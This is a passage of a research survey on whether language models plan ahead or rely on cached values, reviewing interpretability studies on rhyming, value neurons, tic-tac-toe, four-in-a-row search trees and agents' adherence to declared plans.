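Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test requires planning only one word past the next token. The model reads an example about a biologist, followed by "Someone who handles financial records is". It should continue with "an" because the word after that is "accountant".

In Qwen-3 14B, an open model, the description activates features for accounting and accountants at the word "is". These activate other features that promote "an", which the model then writes. So the representation of "accountant" influences a word that comes before "accountant".

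The full test had 458 descriptions, of which 353 called for "a" and 105 for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so Hanna and Ameisen scored the two articles separately. All the models did well on "a", but only the largest were reliable on "an":

| Qwen-3 size | Wrote "an" when needed | Planning features when "an" was needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Never | Seldom active |
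| 4B and 8B | Sometimes, more often at 8B | Far fewer active when the model was wrong |
| 14B | Over 80% of the time | Many active, whether it was right or wrong |

Smaller models sometimes failed even when they could work out the later word. In a similar test, they read that there were five dogs and then four left, and had to complete "Now there". Some wrote "are 1 dog", so they had calculated the number, but it hadn't influenced the verb.

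To test whether the planning features affected the choice of article, the researchers turned them off in cases where a model had chosen correctly. This made "an" less likely where it was the right article. When a model had chosen wrongly, they multiplied the features' activations by five, which made "an" much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help.

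Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, probably because "a" is the default. Suppose a model without a plan gives "a" a 95% chance and "an" 5%. Their scores, before the model converts them to probabilities, differ by about 3. If a planned word adds 4.5 to the score of the article that fits, "an" rises from 5% to 82%, but "a" can rise only from 95% to almost 100%.

Hanna and Ameisen considered two simpler explanations. First, the "accountant" features might promote "an" directly. When the researchers froze all the other features so that only this direct influence remained, the effects became much weaker, and boosting the features hurt about as often as it helped. Second, the model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit. This is less plausible for "is 1 dog", where the researchers found similar planning features.

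The ability didn't carry over to every similar task. When the model had to choose between "el" and "la" before a Spanish noun, it had few planning features, and changing them had little effect.

### Rhymes without much preparation

Couplets test whether a model plans across a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 opening lines, and the 14B model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. They traced how it did this and found a process closer to improvisation than planning. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the model began the next line with little sign of a plan. About halfway through, features that detect the approaching end of a line became active. These features directed the model's attention back to "stayed", and the model copied its sound to end the line on "laid".

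The researchers then suppressed the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The words before the rhyme often changed too, but this doesn't establish backward planning, because the new words might not suit the new rhyme any better than the old words did.

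To find out, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the changed line, then asked the model to complete each one while pushing it towards the new sound. If the changed line had led up to the new rhyme, the model should have found that rhyme more easily there, but it did about equally well with both lines.

The models showed some signs of shorter plans. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word such as "night" became active a few tokens early, before a phrase like "in the night". When the researchers activated such features in ordinary stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that led to the word.

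Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training provides little incentive to plan backward, because a model learning to predict existing text always receives the correct earlier words. If it would have written "a" before "accountant", the training text still provides "an", so the mistake doesn't affect its next prediction. They suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own text may create more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its own poor choices.

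### Where the studies disagree

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To redirect a rhyme, they calculated a steering vector from the model's activations at the end of many first lines. For a change from "-ing" to "-ight", it is:

steering vector = 1.5 × (average for "-ight" lines − average for "-ing" lines)

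They added this vector at a single token. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", one model originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then asked the model to complete what remained. Without the first line, the model should find the intended rhyme more often than chance only if the rest of the second line leads there. All the models passed. Steered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. They concluded that implicit planning is universal and appears in models as small as 1 billion parameters.

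The two tests of backward planning differ in ways that could explain much of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme, which could hide a small contribution from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed both influences, so they could detect a weaker effect. They also counted any result above chance as evidence of planning, even if the model didn't plan reliably. Both groups found that planning gets stronger as models get larger.

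In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test. To pass, a feature had to represent a later word, and suppressing it had to change the next token, change at least one token in between and remove the later word from the text. They gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No group of features passed. The features for "habit" affected the output only when the model reached that word, so they concluded that the model had improvised.

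The same model did seem to plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed. This is consistent with the model planning to write "1", although the feature may also have been part of how it processed the word "second" in the task. Across 60 tasks, the model switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next.

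In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked where in the text the plan is stored. Their probes could decode the coming rhyme from the newline token in the largest models of three families. They then replaced the activations at that token with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, even though the rhyme could be decoded there. Those two models changed their rhyme only when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the rhyme word in the first line, so they seem to use information from that word when generating the second line.

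This makes the results of Maar's group harder to interpret. In most of their models, steering worked at the last word of the first line but had little effect at the newline token. Changing how a model represents "wing" may be similar to giving it a different word to rhyme with. The change still influenced the words before the rhyme, so these models take the rhyme into account before they reach it. But they may be keeping to a sound, such as "-ight", without having chosen a word. There is much narrower evidence that a model has settled on a specific word, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with "rabbit".

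### How close this comes to lookahead over actions

Suppressing "rabbit" is a little like devaluing a rat's food, because the intended outcome is no longer available and the model changes the line before reaching its last word. But the researchers removed "rabbit" from the model's activations, whereas a rat can still think of the devalued food and reject it. Nobody has shown that the model assigns values to "rabbit" and "habit" and picks the better one.

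The model also has less to predict than an agent acting in the world, because it will write the rhyme itself and doesn't need to predict how anything else will respond. To get from "rabbit" to "like a starving", it may rely on learned associations between a target word and phrases that often lead to it. That would combine a representation of a future outcome, as in lookahead, with a cached way of reaching it.

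A planner should also be able to consider alternatives. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) found that models' activations carry information about correct continuations that the models don't go on to write. How far ahead this information reaches depends on the task. The paper doesn't treat these statistical relationships as a direct measure of planning.

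*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses a task that comes closer to choosing an action by its result. The model reads a list of connections that form several equally long paths from one starting point, and it must name the first step on the path that leads to a given target. All the first steps look alike, so the model has to trace the connections in a single forward pass.

A tiny network trained from scratch learned to solve problems up to three steps deep. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after training on the task. GPT-5.4 reached seven with only a few examples and its written reasoning switched off. Each number is the greatest depth at which the model did measurably better than guessing, which doesn't mean it was usually right. Attention patterns suggest that the tiny network worked backward from the target.

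The difficulty seems to be mainly in discovering the method. Models trained on shallower problems could solve some that were eight steps deep, although training directly on problems of six or more steps taught them nothing. Xu and colleagues also point to earlier work in which small networks learned to look at least 15 steps ahead because their training mixed easy and hard problems. When models could write out the steps, they quickly learned to solve 20-step problems.

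Language models can therefore work out where a choice leads without writing anything down, at least over short distances. In this task, though, the prompt lists every connection and each step has only one possible result. An agent deciding whether to delete a file or call a tool would have to predict the results itself.

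## Value estimates and surface cues inside trained language models

An agent with cached control could choose a tool call using a stored estimate of how well similar situations usually turn out, without predicting what the call will do. Researchers have found signals in language models that look like these estimates. It is harder to establish whether a model uses these signals to choose actions and, if so, whether it uses them instead of looking ahead.

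### Neurons that predict a right answer

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, treat a half-written answer to a problem as a state with a value. The value is the probability that the model will reach the right answer if it carries on from there:

V(s) = E[r | s]

Here r is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and E is the average over the ways the model might continue.

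They read this value with a probe trained on the hidden state, the list of numbers that a layer holds after each token. The probe learned by temporal differences, much as a cached controller does. Training brought consecutive estimates closer together and moved the last estimate towards the actual result. If they had trained every estimate on the final result alone, the probe could have relied on fixed features of the question. The probe's training method doesn't show that the language model itself learned this way.

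The team then kept only the neurons that the probe weighted most heavily. A neuron here is a single number in the hidden state. The predictions hardly got worse when fewer than 1% of neurons remained. This held across several models, in both mathematics and coding tasks.

Before a model has written any of its answer, the probe ranks a question the model will get right above one it will get wrong 67% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Ranking the questions by length alone gives 62%, so some of the signal may reflect how hard the question looks. Once the answer is complete, the probe's figure is mostly above 80%.

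Xu and colleagues also silenced the top 1% of value neurons in a 7-billion-parameter model by setting them to zero in one layer at a time. Across four early layers, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%. Silencing random neurons left it at 74.6%. In one of those layers, they also compared reasoning with factual recall:

| Test | Normal accuracy | Value neurons silenced |
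|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| School mathematics | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| Science questions | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| Factual recall, first set | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| Factual recall, second set | 27.2% | 24.2% |

The neurons clearly matter for reasoning, but that is only weak evidence that they carry values. A cached controller that lost its values should still be able to perform its actions but choose badly between them. A model that can no longer do mathematics may have lost something else that the same neurons carry. Xu and colleagues call the experiments preliminary and note that a probe trained on different answers might pick out different neurons, and that the chosen neurons may overlap with those with unusually large activations.

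The signal also doesn't have to come from past reward, as a rat's cached value does. The team compared a base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The two models' top value neurons overlapped by about 44%, compared with about 1% expected by chance. So at least part of the signal was there before anyone rewarded the model for right answers.

### Signals of unexpected progress

The same team looked for prediction errors, which in animals are associated with dopamine. They split each answer into paragraphs and had the model complete the answer several times from the end of each paragraph. They used the share of correct answers to estimate the value at that point, and the change in value from one paragraph to the next as the prediction error. If 3 in 10 attempts succeed before a paragraph and 8 in 10 succeed after it, the error is about +0.5.

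A second probe could predict these errors from a small set of "dopamine neurons". One neuron peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when the model made a mistake. Across all layers, though, the correlation between predicted and actual errors averaged only 0.28, even after the team excluded paragraphs that made little difference to the chance of success.

A language model's weights don't change while it writes, so such a signal could only affect the rest of that answer, not stored values for next time. Although the signal looks like part of a cached learner, Xu and colleagues used it to evaluate options in a search, which looks more like planning. They had three models write four candidates for each new paragraph, and a program kept the one with the highest predicted error. Average accuracy on the mathematics problems was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the program chose at random.

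### An earlier result without reward training

In 2024, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues found similar signals in Llama 3 70B, a model trained only to predict text (*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*). They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active features.

Llama played a simplified two-step task in which a given choice always led to the same place. It first chose left or right, which took it to one of two states without a reward, and then chose again and received a reward. One feature, a little under halfway through the network, correlated at 0.58 with the temporal-difference error of a cached-value model fitted to Llama's choices. When the researchers switched this feature off, Llama earned less and its choices fitted the cached-value model less well.

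The cached-value model also described Llama's choices better than a model based only on immediate reward, and far better than one that repeated past actions. But Demircan and colleagues did not compare it with a lookahead model. A planner would also take later reward into account, and without rare transitions the task provides little evidence to distinguish planning from the use of cached values.

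The signals weren't specific to reward either. When Llama processed a random walk through a network of named places, with no rewards, the team found features that matched a successor representation and the errors an agent would use to learn one. A model trained to predict text may compute many differences between its predictions and the actual text, and some of these will resemble reward prediction errors when the text is about rewards.

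### Planners need values too

Planners also use value estimates, as Leela's tree search does, so a value signal does not show that a model relies on cached control. In a planner, a neuron that tracks expected success might encode the estimated value of the end of a simulated sequence, or the result of a search that has already finished.

*Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex* shows that this happens in brains, using recordings from two macaques performing a two-step task with rare transitions. Neurons in the caudate, part of the striatum, carried estimates of the options' values, and these estimates flipped after a rare transition, as a lookahead controller's values should.

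There is also an older dispute about whether such neurons represent value at all. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv question whether neurons must exist to encode value just because their activity varies with it. The same doubt applies to probes, which can pick up anything that varies with success, including the difficulty of the question.

### Values that affect persistence but not choice

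Even a real estimate of value may influence something other than the model's choice of action. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) studied Qwen3-8B using conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. They subtracted the model's average activations just before a paragraph satisfied the rule from the average just after. This difference is a direction in the model's activations that should represent being on the right track.

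On mathematics problems, pushing the activations along this direction towards high value made the model less likely to backtrack and more likely to report that its answer would be right. Pushing towards low value had the opposite effects.

The researchers then trained 50 copies of the model to pick a particular word from a list. The copies picked their word 88% of the time, up from 27%. But that word scored highest along the value direction in only 36% of trials, up from 21%. So most of the increase in picking the word happened without it scoring highest on this measure of value.

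In a more direct test, Jiang and colleagues pushed one option along the value direction where it appeared in the prompt. This did not make the original model more likely to pick it. Pushing an option along a different direction, found by comparing text written after the first positive feedback with text written before it, raised the model's chance of picking it from 37.7% to 44.1%. They suggest that the second direction represents how good something is, while the first represents the model's confidence in what it is already doing.

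*How's it going*, a summary of work by Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), describes a similar direction in models trained in a maze of emoji chosen to have no emotional associations. They found it by comparing moves that led to rewarded emoji with moves that led to punished ones. The direction also affected confidence and backtracking in models that had never been trained in the maze, so training seems to have used something that already existed in the models. But Han doubts that the trained models "like" the rewarded emoji in other settings, although the team didn't study this rigorously. Reward can apparently act on a general representation of success without making a model favor the rewarded object in every setting.

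### What would show that a stored value picks the action

To show that a model uses a cached value to choose an action, researchers would have to establish that the value drives the choice and that the model doesn't compute the value by looking ahead. Suppose an agent usually searches archive A, which holds sales reports, rather than archive B, which holds customer letters, and researchers find a signal that is higher for A than for B.

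Researchers could swap the two signals at the moment of choice and keep everything else the same. Separately, they could tell the agent that sales reports are now worthless, without mentioning either archive. The agent would then have to connect archive A with its contents, as a rat has to connect the lever with the food.

| How the agent chooses | After swapping the signals | After the reports become worthless |
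|---|---|---|
| A cached value picks the archive | Switches to B | Signal for A stays high, agent stays with A |
| Lookahead computes the value that picks the archive | Switches to B | Signal for A falls, agent switches to B |
| The signal plays no part in the choice | Stays with A | Choice doesn't depend on the signal |

Only the combination of the two tests identifies a cached value. None of the studies above ran both.

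In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) told Gemma-2-9B to pick a number from 1 to 3 and earn that many points, but added that picking 3 would cause pain or that picking 2 would bring pleasure. From the activations for these prompts, they calculated a direction leading from pain to pleasure. Adding more or less of this direction to the model's activations gradually shifted its preference between 2 and 3. An internal signal can therefore influence a choice in the way a value should. But the prompt stated the outcomes, so the signal isn't necessarily a value stored from past reward. It may also partly reflect the prompts' wording, since a simple count of the words in each prompt could distinguish many of the pain prompts from the pleasure prompts.

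### Surface cues in tic-tac-toe

Cached control can also tie responses directly to cues, without values. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation*, Nagar and Tan (2026) studied which features became prominent in small language models as they learned tic-tac-toe. The game has only 5,478 reachable positions, so a full search can find the best move in each. Nagar and Tan trained three models with a kind of reinforcement learning that generates several answers to the same prompt and makes the better ones more likely. They rewarded the models for giving a legal move, using the right format and finding the best move.

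The best model, with 1.5 billion parameters, went from choosing the best move 8.0% of the time to 75.6%. It started so low largely because it rarely chose a legal move. Choosing legal moves at random is a fairer baseline. In positions with at least five legal moves, this would find a best move 39.2% of the time, while the trained model found one 63.6% of the time, closing about 40% of the gap between random and perfect play. The model did almost as well on positions it hadn't trained on, so it hadn't simply memorized the answers.

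Nagar and Tan then mapped the activations in a middle layer, using sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary text. They measured how clearly different kinds of board separated along the map's main axis. Higher numbers mean clearer separation:

| Property of the board | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 | 316 |
| Stage of the game | 274 | 2,330 |
| Strategic situation, such as having to block | 82 | 194 |
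| Symmetry group | 26 | 12 |

The two most prominent properties, both before and after training, can be determined by counting the pieces in the prompt. Strategic situations, symmetries and forks (moves that create two threats at once) stayed weak. Similarly, probes on the raw activations could identify the turn and the stage perfectly before training, but their accuracy on the strategic situation was limited, and training the model didn't improve it. Training changed which information stood out but added none that the probes could detect.

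The model's moves also showed little grasp of symmetry. A rotated or mirrored board is the same position, so a player who understood this would make corresponding moves on both boards. The model did so for 56.7% of pairs from symmetry groups it had trained on and 57.7% of pairs from groups it had never seen. Some of the cases where the moves didn't match are ordinary mistakes, since the model misses the best move on many boards. Its accuracy also fell from 75.6% to 50.3% when the prompt drew the board in characters instead of describing it in words.

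Nagar and Tan conclude that the models improved by relying more on cues in the prompt. The models' behavior fits this conclusion, but the interventions support it less well. When the researchers pushed the middle layers towards representing the other player's turn, the model never switched to that player's moves. They don't report the same test for the stage of the game, which had become the most prominent property. Its prominence in the activations doesn't show that it determines the move, just as being able to read a value from the activations doesn't show that the value does.

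The researchers took 100 pairs of boards that differed in the position of one piece and had different best moves, then copied activations from one board to the other at the point where the model gives its answer. Copying at layer 25 of 28 made the model play the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without copying. Copying at three earlier layers had no effect. This shows that information about the particular board determines the move late in the network. It does not show whether the model used cached responses or lookahead to turn that information into a move.

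These results come from models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and may not hold for frontier systems, which are far larger and train on a much wider range of tasks. Nagar and Tan limit their conclusions to small models, this training method and this game. They also read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model starts its reasoning trace, so they would have missed any lookahead that develops as it writes. Some traces do contain lookahead. In one, the model worked out that a move would force its opponent to block, and then played that move, which was the best one available, although the trace also described the board incorrectly.

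## Lookahead that models write down, and whether they act on it

A reasoning trace can contain lookahead. The tic-tac-toe model, for example, worked out how to force a block and then played that move. But a model can write about the future without basing its choice on what it wrote. It may also have learned to write such traces through model-free training, which doesn't reward it for predicting anything.

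### Why reward can teach a model to think

Writing a thought earns no reward and changes nothing outside the model, so it isn't obvious why training by reward would encourage it. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) explains this with a "thought Markov decision process". A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an agent's states, actions and rewards. The thought version adds a thought state *m*, which for a language model is the text it has written that isn't part of its answer, and thought actions, which change *m* but not the environment's state *s*. At each step, the agent either acts or thinks.

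If a thought changes *m* to *m′*, thinking first is worth:

γ V(s,m′)

Training favors the thought if the discounted value of the agent's position after it is higher than the value of anything the agent could do right away. Suppose the best immediate action is worth 0.4, but the agent behaves so much better after a certain thought that its value from there is 0.8. With γ at 0.9, thinking first is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the agent learns to think. It needs no model of the environment to learn this, because the thought is one more action that tends to lead to reward.

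This works only if the agent already behaves differently in different thought states. Hanna and Corrado illustrated this with a small network that moved around a 5-by-5 grid. They first trained it to imitate an agent that wandered between two opposite corners and output the letter A or B each time it changed destination. Then they rewarded it for visiting one corner and then the other. It learned to output A, walk to the first corner, output B and walk to the second. A pretrained network that couldn't output the letters learned much more slowly, and networks without pretraining never learned the task.

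The letter A triggers a routine that the network has already learned and contains no prediction, so this kind of thinking is closer to cached control than to lookahead. Hanna and Corrado deliberately define thinking without reference to prediction or search. So we can't tell whether a reasoning trace contains lookahead just from knowing that model-free training produced it.

Hanna and Corrado also tested whether language models could benefit from thinking. They asked eleven open models to add five four-digit numbers. The models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 7% when they had to answer at once, and from 29% to 96% when the prompt included the partial sums. Hanna and Corrado supplied these sums themselves, and all were correct. The test shows that partial sums like these would help a model that wrote them, which is the condition their theory requires. Hanna and Corrado did not go on to train the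 models.

Oddly, the theory also implies that a perfect agent never thinks. Once the agent in the example has learned to get 0.8 by acting immediately, thinking first is still worth only 0.72 because it delays the reward. In a simulated corridor, the agent first learned to think before moving, then stopped thinking when it was close to the goal, and finally stopped altogether. A language model that can't do a long sum in a single forward pass may never reach that stage.

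### Turning reasoning into search trees

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models use the future moves they write about by having them play four-in-a-row. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game probably appears less often in training text than chess, so models have fewer memorized games to rely on.

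Each pair of the tournament's 27 models played four games, for a total of 1,404. Thirteen of the models return only summaries of their reasoning, so the team analyzed 9,696 traces from the other 14, which include DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking.

Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 to turn each trace into a search tree. The tree starts from the current board and has a branch for each move the model considered making. If the trace also discusses the opponent's replies, these branch off from that move, and so on. The team compared 140 of the trees with ones a person had made from the same traces. The maximum depth matched in 98.6% of cases and the whole tree in 75%. Most mismatches were small.

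Models that wrote larger trees tended to win more games. A single model, GPT-OSS-120B, also wrote larger trees and won more often at high reasoning effort than at medium, so the extra reasoning seems to help.

However, the trees were shallow. Their greatest depth averaged 1.78 moves, counting each player's turn as one move, and the averages for individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. In a typical trace, the model considers its own move and sometimes the opponent's reply. An earlier study estimated that people plan 4 to 6 moves deep in the same game. Part of the difference may come from the method, because that study fitted a planning model to people's choices, while the figure for language models counts only what they wrote down.

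Models that considered more first moves won more often. Once the team accounted for this, looking further ahead made no detectable difference to a model's win rate.

### Two ways to choose from the same tree

A tree shows which futures a model wrote about, but not whether they affected its choice. To find out, Chen and colleagues compared several rules for choosing a move from a tree. The rules differ in which boards they score, but all use the same formula, which counts patterns such as two or three pieces in an open line and gives credit for pieces near the center.

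Suppose a model considers two moves and two replies to each, and the boards have these scores from the model's point of view:

| | Right after the move | After the first reply | After the second reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Move B | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The full-tree rule assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the model. It therefore values A at −2 and B at 1, and prefers B. The myopic rule looks only at the board right after the model's own move. It values A at 3 and B at 1, and prefers A. Either rule then turns the values into probabilities:

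P(A) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

The myopic rule gives A a probability of 88%, while the full-tree rule gives it 5%. A model's real choices over many turns can therefore show which rule describes it better.

The myopic rule fit better for all 13 models with enough data. Of the 1,748 turns on which only one of the two rules predicted the move correctly, the myopic rule was right on 1,236 and the full-tree rule on 512 (about 29%).

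The team also tried a compromise, which gives the replies a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

V = (1 − w) × (score right after the move) + w × (score after the worst reply)

In the example, A is worth 3 − 5*w* and B is always worth 1, so the preference switches to B when *w* is above 0.4. The fitted weight was close to zero for every model. When the team repeated the analysis with a more general way of scoring boards, the weight was still zero for 10 of the 13 models, but 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for the others. The deeper analysis may therefore have had a real effect on at least one model's choices.

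A myopic player still looks one step ahead, since it has to consider the board after its own move. It evaluates that board by familiar patterns, including the opponent's threats. This can work quite well, and the models that gave the opponent's threats more weight won more games.

Models also make part of the choice before comparing moves, when they list the ones to consider. For models that considered only a few moves, the list largely predicted which one they would play. A move could get onto the list through a cached response or through lookahead inside the network that never reaches the text, and we can't tell which from the trees.

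### Deleting parts of the reasoning

A rule can fit a model's choices without describing how the model made them, so Chen and colleagues also intervened on the traces of three models. They deleted selected paragraphs, returned the edited trace to the model and made it choose a move without further reasoning. They always removed the paragraphs that announced the final decision, because otherwise the model could have copied its answer from them.

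| What the team did to the trace | How often the move changed, for each of the three models |
|---|---|
| Removed only the final decision | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| Also removed everything about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| Instead removed the longest discussion of another move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Removed everything about the chosen move, then restored paragraphs that discuss only the model's own move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
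| Also restored paragraphs about the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

Removing the discussion of the chosen move often changed the model's choice, so the reasoning does affect it. Almost all of that effect came from the paragraphs about the move itself. With those paragraphs back in place, also restoring the discussion of the opponent's replies made little difference.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models write out deep lookahead but do not act on it. The experiment supports the slightly narrower conclusion that the final choice hardly depends on the deeper paragraphs once the rest of the text is there. Those paragraphs may still have influenced the rest of the text when the model wrote it. For example, a model might examine several replies and then write that its move looks strong. Because that verdict mentions only the model's own move, the team would have restored it, along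 with whatever the model had learned from the deeper analysis.

Ignoring deep lines may also be reasonable. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's picture of the board could become less reliable with each imagined move, which would be a good reason to trust the early moves more. Daw and colleagues gave a similar reason why a rat's brain might stop relying on lookahead for actions several steps from the food. Alternatively, the networks may be unable to carry a value back from the end of a long written line to the move that started it. The study doesn't decide between these explanations, and it covers only one game.

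### More candidates, but no deeper search

Training that rewards good moves might fix this by teaching models to look further ahead. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) built their own models, so they could observe how such training affects written search. They trained small language models on human chess games and then on example traces containing only chess moves, arranged as a tree of possible continuations. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on puzzles, with a reward of 1 if the model found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

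They tracked how the traces of two models, with 20 million and 50 million parameters, changed during this last stage. The trees became wider, but their maximum depth stayed about the same or fell slightly. The moves in the trees improved, including the replies the models predicted from the opponent. Both models became more likely to include the right move among their candidates and to play the best of the moves they had considered. But even after 1,000 training steps, few traces from the larger model contained a line that followed the solution for four moves.

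So training improved the written search, mostly because the models listed better candidate moves and chose better among them. The reward depends only on the moves played, and a model can often earn it by listing the right first move and recognizing that it is good. That may be easier to learn than accurately following a long line of moves. The models also started from the format of the example traces, which could have limited how deep they searched.

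These results also fit Hanna and Corrado's claim that the effect of reward depends on what a model can already do. Models that predicted human games better before reinforcement learning did better on puzzles afterwards. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favored. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred.

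### Plans that agents declare and then leave

An agent that fixes software or uses a website has to carry out many steps, and it can write a plan before it begins. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compared such plans with what the agents then did. It tested three open models on four sets of tasks: household chores simulated in text (ALFWorld), website tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena), and software bug fixes (SWE-bench Verified).

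In the basic setup, the model wrote a plan and then worked through the task in the standard ReAct loop of reasoning and acting. The plan stayed in its input, but nothing forced the agent to follow it. Oota and colleagues counted a run as keeping to the plan if the agent carried out every checkable step in the planned order, even if it took other actions in between.

On three of the four sets of tasks, the agents kept to their plans in only 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model. On the fourth, WebArena, they did so in 42% to 68%. They kept to longer plans less often. In ALFWorld, they kept to 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

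The team then built programs that enforce the structure of a plan. The model declares one of four types of plan, and a program runs the agent accordingly:

- **Predefined:** the agent follows a fixed list of steps.
- **Sequential:** the agent carries out one step at a time and can revise the rest.
- **Hierarchical:** a coordinator divides the task into subgoals and hands them to workers.
- **Search:** the agent carries out several complete plans, each from a fresh start, and a judge picks the best run without knowing which ones succeeded.

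In ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate rose from 0.48 to as much as 0.92. That comparison sets a written plan that nobody enforced against the Search program, which makes about 3.3 full attempts at each task. The other results with the same model help to separate the effect of structure from the effect of extra attempts:

| How the agent worked | Share of ALFWorld tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No declared plan | 0.44 |
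| Declared plan, not enforced | 0.48 |
| Three attempts without a plan, judge picks one | 0.53 |
| The type of plan the model declared, enforced | 0.72 |
| Hierarchical for every task | 0.84 |
| Search for every task | 0.92 |

Extra attempts alone explain little of the improvement. Even if a task counts as solved when any of the three attempts without a plan succeeded, the success rate is only 0.60. Enforcing the type of plan the model had chosen raised success from 0.48 to 0.72, which is the fairest measure of what an agent gains when a program makes it follow the type of plan it declared. With the same model, the gain was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where success rose from 0.36 to 0.42, and success stayed about the same on WebArena.

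The written plans themselves seem to have had little influence. Adding a plan barely raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success in ALFWorld, and it was hardly more likely to succeed on tasks where another model rated the plan higher.

### When leaving a plan makes sense

An agent may drop a planned step because it has learned something that makes the step pointless. An agent controlled by lookahead would often have to do this, since a good planner recomputes its plan when the situation changes. The rule that Oota and colleagues used counts any missing step against the agent, even in these cases.

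In one of the paper's example runs, the agent adapted its plan sensibly but then got stuck. It had to heat a tomato and throw it away, and it had declared two possible plans, one for a tomato in the fridge and one for a tomato on the countertop. It opened the fridge, then went to the countertop and took the tomato from there, which is a sensible way to combine the two plans. It heated the tomato in the microwave, but then kept opening, closing and examining the microwave, and the recorded actions end before the tomato is in the garbage can.

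The measure is also noisy. Two people independently judged 100 ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71% of them. Their agreement was only 0.35 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The automatic rule agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. Most of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's plans in ALFWorld were also of the sequential type, which allows for revision, so it is a little unfair to count every departure from such a plan as a failure to follow it.

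Still, sensible adaptation can't explain all of the departures. If the agents usually left their plans for good reasons, forcing them to follow a fixed plan should have made them worse, but in ALFWorld it didn't. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a success rate of 0.56 when every task was run with the Predefined program, which allows no revision, compared with 0.48 when it was free to leave its plan. One of the other models did about equally well either way, and the third did far better with the fixed plan. All three did better still with the Sequential program, which revises the plan explicitly. Explicit revision therefore seems to help in a way that drifting from the plan doesn't, but this comparison is only suggestive because the programs also differ in other ways.

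Agents that depart from a plan may also be returning to a familiar routine. *From Plan to Action* (2026), a study of programming agents, reports that agents without a plan follow a problem-solving strategy they have internalized, which partly overlaps with the standard plan. This makes even the runs that match the plan harder to interpret, because a match is no evidence that the plan guided the agent if it would have taken the same steps anyway.

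### Agents that act without checking

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) used 50 tasks, such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and assigning hospital beds. Unlike household chores and software repairs, these tasks come with a complete list of which actions are possible. The language models read a description in ordinary language, while a formal model of the task determined whether each action was possible, whether the agent had reached the goal and whether any solution existed.

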